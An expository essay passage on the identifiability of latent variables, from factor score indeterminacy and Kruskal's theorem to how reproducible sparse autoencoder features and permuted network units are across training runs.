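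This reply does not work for systems without gaps. Suppose the guard's position is a string of 20 bits, and at each step the process replaces the first bit by a fresh coin toss with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Each bit lasts about twice as long as the one before. After 1,024 steps, the early bits have almost certainly been replaced and the late ones probably have not, but several in the middle could easily have gone either way. Whichever bits we keep as the latent, the total error is at least 1.7 bits, compared with 0.045 bits for the guard over 10 steps. Doubling the number of steps shifts this uncertain middle along by one bit without reducing the error much, until nearly all 20 bits are likely to have been replaced. Random walks and magnets near their critical temperature also have structure at every scale, so a modeller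 who wants a single level for them has to base the choice on something other than a gap.

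## What else differs once labels and rotations are removed?

Latent variables at the same level of coarse-graining can also differ. They can have the same entropy and fit the data equally well, yet disagree about individual cases. A larger sample does not help to choose between them, but observing more variables often does.

### Two doctors who agree 80% of the time

Suppose two doctors examine the same patients for a disease. Each doctor diagnoses it in half of the patients, and the two agree on 80% of all patients. The observables are the two diagnoses, and the latent variable is whether the patient is ill. We want to know how often each doctor is right.

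Assume that half of the patients are ill and that the doctors make their mistakes independently. The first doctor is right with probability a and the second with probability b, for ill and healthy patients alike. The doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.8,

which we can rewrite as

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.6.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has a continuum of solutions. Here are five of them:

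| First doctor is right | Second doctor is right | When they disagree, the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 83% | 79% |
| 89% | 89% | 50% |
| 83% | 95% | 21% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% |

Swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" replaces a by 1 − a and b by 1 − b, which gives a second set of solutions with a between 0 and 20%. If we count these as relabellings, only the half of the continuum with a between 80% and 100% remains. At one end of that range the latent is the first doctor's diagnosis, and at the other end it is the second doctor's.

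Every latent in the table has an entropy of 1 bit, so none is a coarse-graining of another. They are not relabellings either, because their joint distributions with the diagnoses differ. Data from more patients, however many, would not show which row is correct, although a patient whose doctors disagree would want to know.

The problem is worse without the symmetry assumptions, because the model then has five unknowns (the share of patients who are ill, and each doctor's accuracy for ill and for healthy patients), while the data contain only three independent probabilities. Factor analysis has the same problem. If two tests have a correlation of 0.6, any two loadings whose product is 0.6 explain it. Steiger notes in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s* that two tests never determine the noise variances of a one-factor model, and four tests never determine those of a two-factor model.

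### What a third observable adds

Now suppose that a third doctor, who is right with probability c, examines the same patients. This doctor agrees with the first on 70% of them and with the second on 68.75%. If we write u = 2a − 1, v = 2b − 1 and w = 2c − 1, the three rates of agreement give

uv = 0.6, uw = 0.4 and vw = 0.375.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives u² = 0.64, so u is 0.8 or −0.8. In the positive solution, the doctors are right 90%, 87.5% and 75% of the time. The negative solution is the same with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, so the latent is now unique up to its labels.

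Joseph Kruskal proved a general version of this in 1977. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, restate it for a latent variable with r values, or classes. For each of three observables, we make a matrix with one row per class, which lists the probabilities of the observable's values in that class. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. The data determine all the probabilities in the model, up to the names of the classes, if three conditions hold:

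- The latent satisfies mediation.
- The modeller knows r, and every class has a positive probability.
- The three Kruskal ranks satisfy I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to at least 6. Each matrix has only two rows, so each rank must be 2, which means every doctor's diagnoses must depend on whether the patient is ill. If the third doctor tosses a coin instead, the two rows of that doctor's matrix are equal, its rank falls to 1, and the continuum returns.

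Kruskal also pointed out that two observables never give a unique answer when there are two or more classes. Their joint probability table is a product of two matrices, and one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them, much like a rotation in factor analysis. If the inserted matrix is close enough to the identity, the new factors usually still contain valid probabilities.

With more classes, three yes-or-no observables are too few. For three classes, their ranks add up to at most 6, but the theorem requires 8. Allman and colleagues combine observables to reach 8. Five yes-or-no observables can form two pairs and a single one, and a pair has four possible values, so its matrix can have rank 3. The total is then 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no observables are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is nine observables for 10 classes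 and 15 for 100.

This result is generic, meaning that it can fail only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. For example, if two classes give identical probabilities for every observable, only their combined size affects the distribution of the data. Allman and colleagues argue that generic uniqueness is enough for most data analysis. Generic uniqueness also explains why biologists could use such models to classify bacteria for decades, even though the models are not strictly identifiable.

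Counting parameters is not a safe substitute for these conditions, because a model can have fewer parameters than the data have independent probabilities and still lack a unique answer. Leo Goodman described a model with three classes and four yes-or-no observables. It has 14 parameters, and the data contain 15 independent probabilities. The model's possible predictions form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings give the same predictions.

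A unique answer can also be wrong if mediation fails. Suppose the first and third doctors trained together and tend to make the same mistakes. They are still right 90% and 75% of the time, but they are both wrong about 5% of patients, instead of the 2.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. They now agree on 75% of patients, and the same calculation gives accuracies of 95%, 84% and 78%. This solution is unique up to labels but wrong about all three doctors, and because it fits the data perfectly, we couldn't detect the mistake from the diagnoses alone.

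### Many factors for the same loadings

The data can determine every parameter of a model without determining the latent variable. The statistician E. B. Wilson noticed this when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that almost a century later, few textbooks mention the problem.

Suppose that a single factor ξ, with variance 1, affects several tests:

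xⱼ = λⱼ ξ + noise,

where λⱼ is the loading of test j. We know all the loadings and noise variances exactly, and with one factor there is nothing to rotate. Let ξ̂ be the best linear prediction of the factor from the tests, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that it accounts for. The factor then has two parts,

ξ = ξ̂ + τ,

where τ has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with every test.

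We can replace τ with any other variable τ′ that has the same variance and is also uncorrelated with the tests. Then ξ′ = ξ̂ + τ′ has variance 1 and the same covariance with each test as ξ. If we subtract λⱼ ξ′ from each test, the remainders are uncorrelated with ξ′ and with each other. So ξ′ satisfies every equation of the model with the same loadings and noise variances.

The correlation between the two versions of the factor is ρ² plus the covariance of τ and τ′. That covariance cannot be lower than −(1 − ρ²), the value it has when τ′ = −τ. The lowest possible correlation is therefore

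ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

Louis Guttman published this result in 1955. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) describes it geometrically. Every version of the factor makes the same angle with ξ̂, so the versions form a cone around it, and the two most different ones lie on opposite sides. When ρ² = 0.5, the angle is 45 degrees, so opposite sides of the cone are at right angles and two valid versions of the same factor can be uncorrelated.

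If p tests all have the same loading λ, the best prediction gives them equal weights, and

ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²).

For three tests with loadings of 0.7, this is 1.47/1.98, or about 0.74, so two versions can have a correlation of only 0.48. For thirty such tests, ρ² is 14.7/15.21, or about 0.97, and the lowest correlation is 0.93. Weaker loadings make the problem much worse:

| Number of tests | ρ², loadings of 0.7 | Lowest correlation | ρ², loadings of 0.4 | Lowest correlation |
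|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If the factor is Gaussian and three tests each have a loading of 0.7, the two most different versions of the factor put 34% of students on opposite sides of the average. With thirty such tests, the figure is 12%. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that ρ² should be at least 0.5 and preferably 0.8 or 0.9. The minimum of 0.5 is lenient, since two versions can still be uncorrelated at that value. With loadings of 0.7, two tests are enough to reach 0.5, five to reach 0.8 and ten to reach 0.9.

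ξ and ξ′ have the same joint distribution with the observables but are not isomorphic, like the two friends' reports of the same coin.

### Does the indeterminacy matter?

Psychologists have disagreed about this for decades. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that the problem arises from treating the factor as an unknown constant instead of a random variable. In his view, there is one factor, the tests leave us uncertain about its value, and we should report that uncertainty as a posterior distribution. With three tests, a 95% interval for a student's ability extends about 1.0 on either side of the prediction, which is wide given that the standard deviation among all students is 1. With thirty tests, it extends only 0.36. On this view, the tests are like an inaccurate thermometer, which leaves us uncertain about a room's one temperature.

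Steiger disagrees. He stresses that the indeterminacy remains even when we know the whole population's covariances, so it isn't a sampling problem. Infinitely many variables satisfy the equations, and they can differ substantially from one another. These differences also affect what we can say about variables outside the model. With three tests, later earnings could correlate 0.51 with one version of the factor and −0.51 with another, if earnings depended only on τ. A psychologist who wants to call the factor "intelligence" has to say which version that is, and the loadings don't identify it.

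Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that we should measure the uncertainty, but denies that this resolves the problem. The best prediction still doesn't behave as the factor should under the model. For three tests, its variance is 0.74 instead of 1, and it correlates with the remainders it leaves in the tests.

Both sides calculate the same number, 1 − ρ². Bartholomew calls it the posterior variance, and Guttman's construction uses it as the variance of the arbitrary part. They disagree about whether anything makes one version the true factor. Bartholomew's view is convincing for temperature, because we can measure temperature in other ways and it has effects outside the model. If all we know about a factor is that it satisfies the equations, as with one newly extracted from a questionnaire, Steiger's objection seems right. However, the objection applies to far more than factor analysis, since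 any model that infers a person's ability from a few test answers also leaves that ability partly undetermined.

Some psychologists reply that a factor belongs to an infinite domain of possible tests, and that all of these tests together would determine it, though we have given only a few. Steiger says that the indeterminacy disappears only in a "factor analytic never-never land". He also considers the argument circular, because nobody has said how to define the domain without already knowing the factor.

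An example supports him. Two psychologists start with the same three tests, which have loadings of 0.7. One adds 27 tests that measure ξ̂ + τ, and the other adds 27 that measure ξ̂ − τ, all with the same loadings. Each psychologist's 30 tests fit a one-factor model perfectly and predict their own factor with a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation between the two factors is only 0.48. The psychologists would discover this if they gave all 57 tests to the same students, because a single factor would no longer fit. So adding tests makes a factor determinate, but which factor it is depends on which tests are added.

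We can avoid the indeterminacy by replacing the factor with a weighted sum of the tests, which Steiger calls a component. We can calculate a component exactly but, unlike the factor, it doesn't explain all the correlations between the tests. The unexplained part is small when there are many tests. After we subtract the effect of the total score from three equally good tests, the remainders have correlations of −0.5 with each other. With thirty tests, these correlations are only −0.03.

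### What happens as the number of tests grows

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of observables, or features, goes to infinity. For one factor and independent noise, we can see why from the formula

1 − ρ² = 1 / (1 + Σ λⱼ²/ψⱼ),

where ψⱼ is the noise variance of test j. A test with a loading of 0.7 has a noise variance of 0.51 and adds 0.49/0.51 = 0.96 to the sum. The sum therefore grows without limit as we add such tests, and the arbitrary part of the factor shrinks to nothing. All the versions in the cone then become indistinguishable from the best prediction.

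The theorem covers any fixed number of factors, under these main conditions:

- The same factor model continues to hold as features are added.
- Each factor affects a fixed fraction of the features.
- The effects that aren't zero, measured relative to the noise, stay above some positive limit.

The last condition allows weak features, but they can't keep getting weaker indefinitely. Suppose the terms λⱼ²/ψⱼ are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 1.65, so ρ² never exceeds 0.62, and two versions of the factor can have a correlation as low as 0.24 even with infinitely many tests.

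The first condition is the hardest to check. Both psychologists with thirty tests satisfied it, although their factors differed. Peeters's theorem shows that a large enough set of features determines its factor, but it leaves open Steiger's question of which features belong in the set.

A finite number of tests can occasionally be enough. The theorem assumes that every test contains some noise of its own, but if a test contains none and depends on a single factor, it is that factor on another scale. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* gives exact conditions for finitely many variables, including cases of this kind.

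Peeters concludes that factor models may be unsuitable for traditional questionnaires and work best with hundreds or thousands of features. In that range, the best linear prediction recovers the factors even if they aren't Gaussian. Peeters also gives an algorithm for data with more features than observations, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of features. Forcing many loadings to be zero makes the results easier to read but discards information about the factors, so Peeters prefers to keep all the loadings and rotate them.

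Factors of factors are much harder to determine. Suppose that a general ability affects three special abilities with loadings of 0.7, and that each special ability affects thousands of tests. The tests determine the special abilities almost perfectly, but there are only three of them, so ρ² for the general ability is at most 0.74, however many tests of those abilities are added.

Peeters relates this to posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, which are neural generators trained together with a second network that infers the latents. When a latent collapses, its posterior equals its prior, so the data provide no information about it. This is the extreme case ρ² = 0, in which one valid version of a factor can be the exact negative of another. Peeters argues that collapse is a form of factor indeterminacy, not a fault of the training method, and expects it to get worse with each additional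 generative layer. In the linear model, collapse can occur without any fault in training, but this doesn't rule out training as a cause in nonlinear networks, where other researchers have blamed local optima and the training objective.

### When the distribution of the latent is also unknown

Factor analysis assumes a particular distribution for the latents. As we saw in the first section, the parameters in Cui and Xu's model of yes-or-no test answers are ambiguous when this distribution is unknown. If we require the latents to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, the only affine ambiguity left is rotations and reflections. But even if we disregard those, some non-affine ambiguity remains.

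The ambiguity remains because p questions have 2ᵖ possible patterns of answers, so the data contain only 2ᵖ − 1 independent probabilities, while a density can change in infinitely many ways. Suppose ability has a standard Gaussian distribution and someone makes one question very slightly easier in the model. Cui and Xu construct a new density for ability that exactly offsets the change. It differs from the Gaussian only between −1 and 1, and it can have the same mean, variance and further moments up to any chosen order, so fixing more moments never removes the ambiguity.

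Even the number of latents can be ambiguous. If a second latent has a small enough effect on the answers, a model with only the first latent can make the same predictions with a different latent distribution. By contrast, the uniqueness results of Allman and colleagues require a known, finite number of classes.

In practice, this ambiguity in the parameters is usually tiny, as Cui and Xu's bound suggests. They also measured it numerically along several directions. With one latent and six questions, they could multiply all the slopes by at most about 1 + 10⁻³⁴ before the predictions had to change. The ambiguity was larger with three latents, but it also fell quickly as they added questions.

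The distribution of ability is harder to determine. Its bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√p, so halving the bound takes four times as many questions. This is still good enough to estimate many averages, such as the share of the population that would answer a new question correctly.

Individual abilities remain uncertain long after the parameters are well estimated. With six continuous tests that each have a loading of 0.7, two versions of a factor can have a correlation as low as 0.70, and yes-or-no answers generally give less information about a person than continuous scores. A school could therefore know almost exactly how its questions work and still be unable to tell which of two students is more able.

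## What remains when the features of trained networks are matched?

A researcher can train a neural network twice on the same data, remove the differences that are only relabelling, and count the differences that remain. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models.

### Pairing the features of two autoencoders

When a language model reads a piece of text, its units take on values that form a list of numbers h. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction dᵢ belongs to a feature, and the encoder computes how active each feature is:

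z = σ(Wh + b).

The decoder then rebuilds the original list as

ĥ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ + c.

Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero. A ReLU autoencoder encourages zeros by penalizing the sum of the zᵢ. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest zᵢ and sets the rest to zero.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an autoencoder's features changes its weights but leaves the features the same. They therefore pair each feature of one run with one feature of the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. (The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.) This amounts to comparing two orbits under reordering, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. There is no need to adjust for scale because every dᵢ has length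 1.

### How many features recur?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

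Comparing more runs matched surprisingly few additional features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one run were still missing from the other eight. Some of the missing features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another run responded to groups of characters inside longer words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained several types of autoencoder three times each and measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between paired features. TopK autoencoders scored 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

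An average similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that the runs share 80% of their features. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8 but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, since 83% of the pairs in one of Song and colleagues' comparisons had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose did on Pythia, and for each type of autoencoder they chose the sparsity that gave the highest consistency, which for TopK on Pythia was 20 active features at a time. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries and fewer active features increase the overlap.

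The two papers also differ on which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, but in Song and colleagues' tests ReLU autoencoders scored lowest, with 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma. Many of their ReLU features on Pythia were almost never active, and such features lower the average.

A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and also compared other types. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

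| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU autoencoders were the most stable but rebuilt the activations least accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues gave inactive features an extra training signal, which may be why their ReLU autoencoders did so much better than those of Song and colleagues. Longer training made the TopK autoencoders more stable, but only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

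The number of active features can matter more than the table suggests. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. The paper also predicts stability from a single run, using six statistics that rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

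### Why do some features fail to recur?

Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem much like the earlier one for dictionary learning. It assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and that no two combinations of at most k features give the same sum. It also requires k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features as the number of activations, which is about 10¹³³ for 16,384 features and k = 20. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, so the theorem can't by itself explain a score of 0.82.

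Their experiments with artificial data show more clearly what goes wrong. When the data contained 80 true features and the autoencoder had room for 160, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run. With surplus features, there were several good ways to represent the same concept, and different runs learned different ones. With 800 true features and room for only 80, the two scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

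Rare features were also less consistent. On Pythia, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times.

Gerasimov and colleagues found another cause of instability, similar to the rotation problem in factor analysis. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they occupied in one run also accounted for most of the unstable features in another. The unstable features therefore lay in largely the same subspace in both runs, but each run divided it into different directions.

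They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. One would expect this from the uniqueness theorem, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different combinations of these features can give the same sum.

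Pairing features one to one cannot detect such agreement. A researcher could instead compare whole subspaces, treating any change of directions within a subspace as relabelling. This would recover what the runs have in common but lose the individual features that made the autoencoder useful for interpretation. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their experiment shows one way instability can arise, and that some unstable features may have other causes.

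The unstable features mattered less than one would expect from their number. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Stability also helped identify meaningless features. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had features with plausible automatic explanations, but few of these recurred.

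### Do larger autoencoders find the same features?

Changing the size of the dictionary produces another kind of mismatch. With a larger dictionary, an autoencoder may split a feature for mathematics into separate features for algebra and geometry. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call stitching.

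They add one feature from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature is novel, because it contains information that the smaller autoencoder missed. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice. They call this second kind a reconstruction feature, and it should replace its counterparts in the smaller autoencoder instead of being added alongside them.

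Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature of the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. They linked the remaining features whose similarity was above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. Adding the novel features and swapping the groups turned an autoencoder with 768 features into one with 1,536, and the error fell on average at both stages. They repeated this up to 12,288 features.

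Of the 1,536 features in the second autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the first. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase in the larger one.

Some reconstruction features combined several features of the smaller autoencoder. Suppose each image shows a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for any image. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active. The penalty on active features favours the second arrangement, although that arrangement adds no information.

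As whole sets, the six features and the nine are isomorphic, since each set determines the colour and the shape. But reordering cannot turn one set into the other, because they have different numbers of features. The single feature "blue" is a coarse-graining of the nine combinations that merges the three blue ones. The two autoencoders therefore encode the same information about the image but divide it at different levels.

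To test whether features of large autoencoders are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" described 49,152 features using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each feature. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into meta-features that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

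The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. In a test with 1,000 features, a language model picked the original feature from five options using descriptions of the active meta-features. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-features explained only 55% of the variance of the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Relabelling cannot determine which size to use, as with other choices of level.

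### When a general feature has exceptions

Splitting does not always produce a tidy hierarchy. Suppose one feature responds to words that start with L, and another responds to "lion". When the model reads "lion", both should be active. The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the L direction to the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then means "starts with L, unless the word is lion", even though it looks like a feature for "starts with L".

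*A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and shows that it results from training for sparsity when the underlying features form a hierarchy. The paper found it in hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, and argues that changing their size or sparsity is not enough to prevent it. No information need be lost, since someone who sees both features can still work out whether the word starts with L, but the general feature alone gives the wrong answer for "lion".

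Autoencoders of different sizes may learn different features because the level of detail changes or because training is unstable. Comparing autoencoders trained with different random seeds helps to separate these causes. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders, 43% of the features had no close counterpart when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2, including Leask and colleagues' study, found that more than 90% of features recurred between seeds. Most of the mismatch between sizes is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in training. It reflects finer features, combined features and information that the smaller autoencoder left out.

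When two runs have the same size and sparsity, the mismatch comes from training, but it can still involve differences in the level of detail. One run might use a spare feature to split mathematics, while another uses one to split chemistry. Absorption could also vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of their results, because allowing more active features should reduce it, yet doing so made their runs agree less.

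### Reordering the units of whole networks

Researchers can also match the units of the language models or image classifiers themselves. As in the small network described earlier, the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings.

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, and averaging their weights may then fail to preserve that function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1. A second network with the same units in the opposite order has incoming weights −1 and 1. Both incoming weights average to 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. If we swap the second network's units before averaging, the two sets of weights are identical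 and the averaged network still computes |x|.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed methods for finding a good reordering of the units in large networks. One method matches units whose weights are similar. Finding the best match for all layers at once is NP-hard, so the method improves the match one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

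To judge the result, Ainsworth and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the weights of one network to those of the other. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the average loss at its two ends. For two independently trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reordering removed the barrier. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it only reduced the barrier. They suspected that wider networks would do better. The method also worked poorly early in training.

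They also constructed a counterexample in which no reordering removes the barrier between two good solutions. Ordinary training did not produce these solutions, so whether reordering works depends on how the networks were trained as well as on their design. Even a zero barrier shows only that the reordered networks lie in the same region of low loss, and their units may still differ.

To match more than two networks, the original method reorders each one to fit the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network if the others are not yet aligned. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results in the same way, so that eight networks take three rounds.

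Later work considered larger groups than reorderings. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Some parts of a network allow only reorderings or sparse mixtures of units, others allow rotations and reflections, and linear parts allow any invertible matrix.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes such symmetries inside the attention heads of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A head compares "query" and "key" vectors through their dot products. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix leaves these dot products unchanged if the keys are multiplied by the matrix's inverse transpose. For vectors with 64 entries, the matrix has 4,096 adjustable numbers. The head's output has a similar freedom, and reordering whole heads removes neither.

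Reordering units can still be useful when a network has other symmetries too. In a linear network, an invertible matrix can mix the hidden units without changing the output. Invertible matrices fall into two separate pieces, those with positive and negative determinants, because any path between them must pass through a determinant of zero. Swapping two units flips the sign of the determinant, which moves a matrix from one piece to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, for a family of linear networks with invertible weights, a continuous but not necessarily straight path of perfect solutions can connect any two perfect solutions after suitable reordering.

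### Can training select one representation?

In linear networks, too, the output only weakly constrains the hidden layer. If a network computes W₂W₁x, its hidden representation of x is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes this representation to QW₁x but keeps the output the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. In one of their solutions, the hidden representations of the input items form the outline of an elephant, yet the network solves its task perfectly.

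Some extra requirements remove most of this freedom. For a given dataset, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same hidden representation up to rotation and reflection. Braun and colleagues found that a network must use a representation specific to its task to withstand random changes to its weights. It does not need such a representation to withstand noise in its inputs or to do well on new data.

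The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), may favour particular solutions. It adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data, which acts approximately like a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks that have the smallest penalty among all those that minimise the ordinary loss. They prove that any two of these networks have the same hidden representations up to rotation and overall scale. This holds for every pair of hidden layers, even if the networks differ in width and depth or one was trained on inputs that had undergone an invertible linear transformation. Most solutions that minimise only the ordinary loss do not match in this way.

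A small case shows how the penalty works. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer has to reproduce two independent inputs with variance 1, and that the target values contain independent noise, also with variance 1. A second network has the same task but receives the second input multiplied by 4. Let its hidden layer contain h₁ times the first original input and h₂ times the second, so that the output layer has to divide by h₁ and h₂. The gradient penalty is then proportional to

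17(1/h₁² + 1/h₂²) + 2(h₁² + h₂²).

The factor 17 is the total variance of the network's inputs, 1 + 16. It applies to both terms in the first bracket, so the penalty is smallest when h₁ = h₂ = 1.71. The same calculation gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 for the first network, so the two representations differ only in scale.

If we penalise large weights instead, a common practice called weight decay, the quantity to minimise for the second network is

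h₁² + h₂²/16 + 1/h₁² + 1/h₂².

This gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, while the first network still has h₁ = h₂ = 1. No rotation or change of scale makes these match. So although small weights determine the representation for one dataset, as Braun and colleagues showed, they do not determine it across two versions of the same data.

Ziyin and Chuang list several other things that break the match, including transformed target values, information that only one network receives, and training in infinitely small steps without noise, where the result depends on the starting weights. Their theorem describes the minima of an approximate loss and doesn't prove that SGD reaches them, although they report that experiments with deep linear networks agree with it. Measured similarities between large models are only around 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

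### When the stimuli have a symmetry of their own

A low similarity score does not necessarily mean that two networks work differently. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that networks can differ by more than a rotation and still perform the same task equally well.

Suppose that four neurons encode a compass direction, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The whole set of preferred directions can be turned by any angle:

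| Preferred directions | Response to east | Response to north | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, north, west, south | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Northeast, northwest, southwest, southeast | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

Both sets of responses determine the compass direction exactly, so they are isomorphic. But rotation preserves dot products, and these differ between the two sets, so no rotation can turn one into the other. The two sets will therefore differ under any comparison based on dot products, including the common measure CKA.

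The problem shrinks with more neurons of the same kind. The largest change in similarity is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, noisy training made 15 neurons line up along only four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small autoencoders to reproduce a single handwritten character at 180 angles. They estimated how far each network's set of preferred angles was rotated. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, pairs that differed more in this rotation had lower CKA similarity, with a correlation of −0.91. The rotation had almost no correlation with how accurately the networks reproduced the images.

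They call this angle a gauge, but note that, unlike a gauge in physics, it can be observed by anyone who records the neurons. A measure that ignores the angle must account for the symmetry of the stimuli, which researchers may not know. The angle is irrelevant only for tasks that treat all orientations alike. If upright characters matter more than tilted ones, two networks with different preferred angles may not be equally useful.
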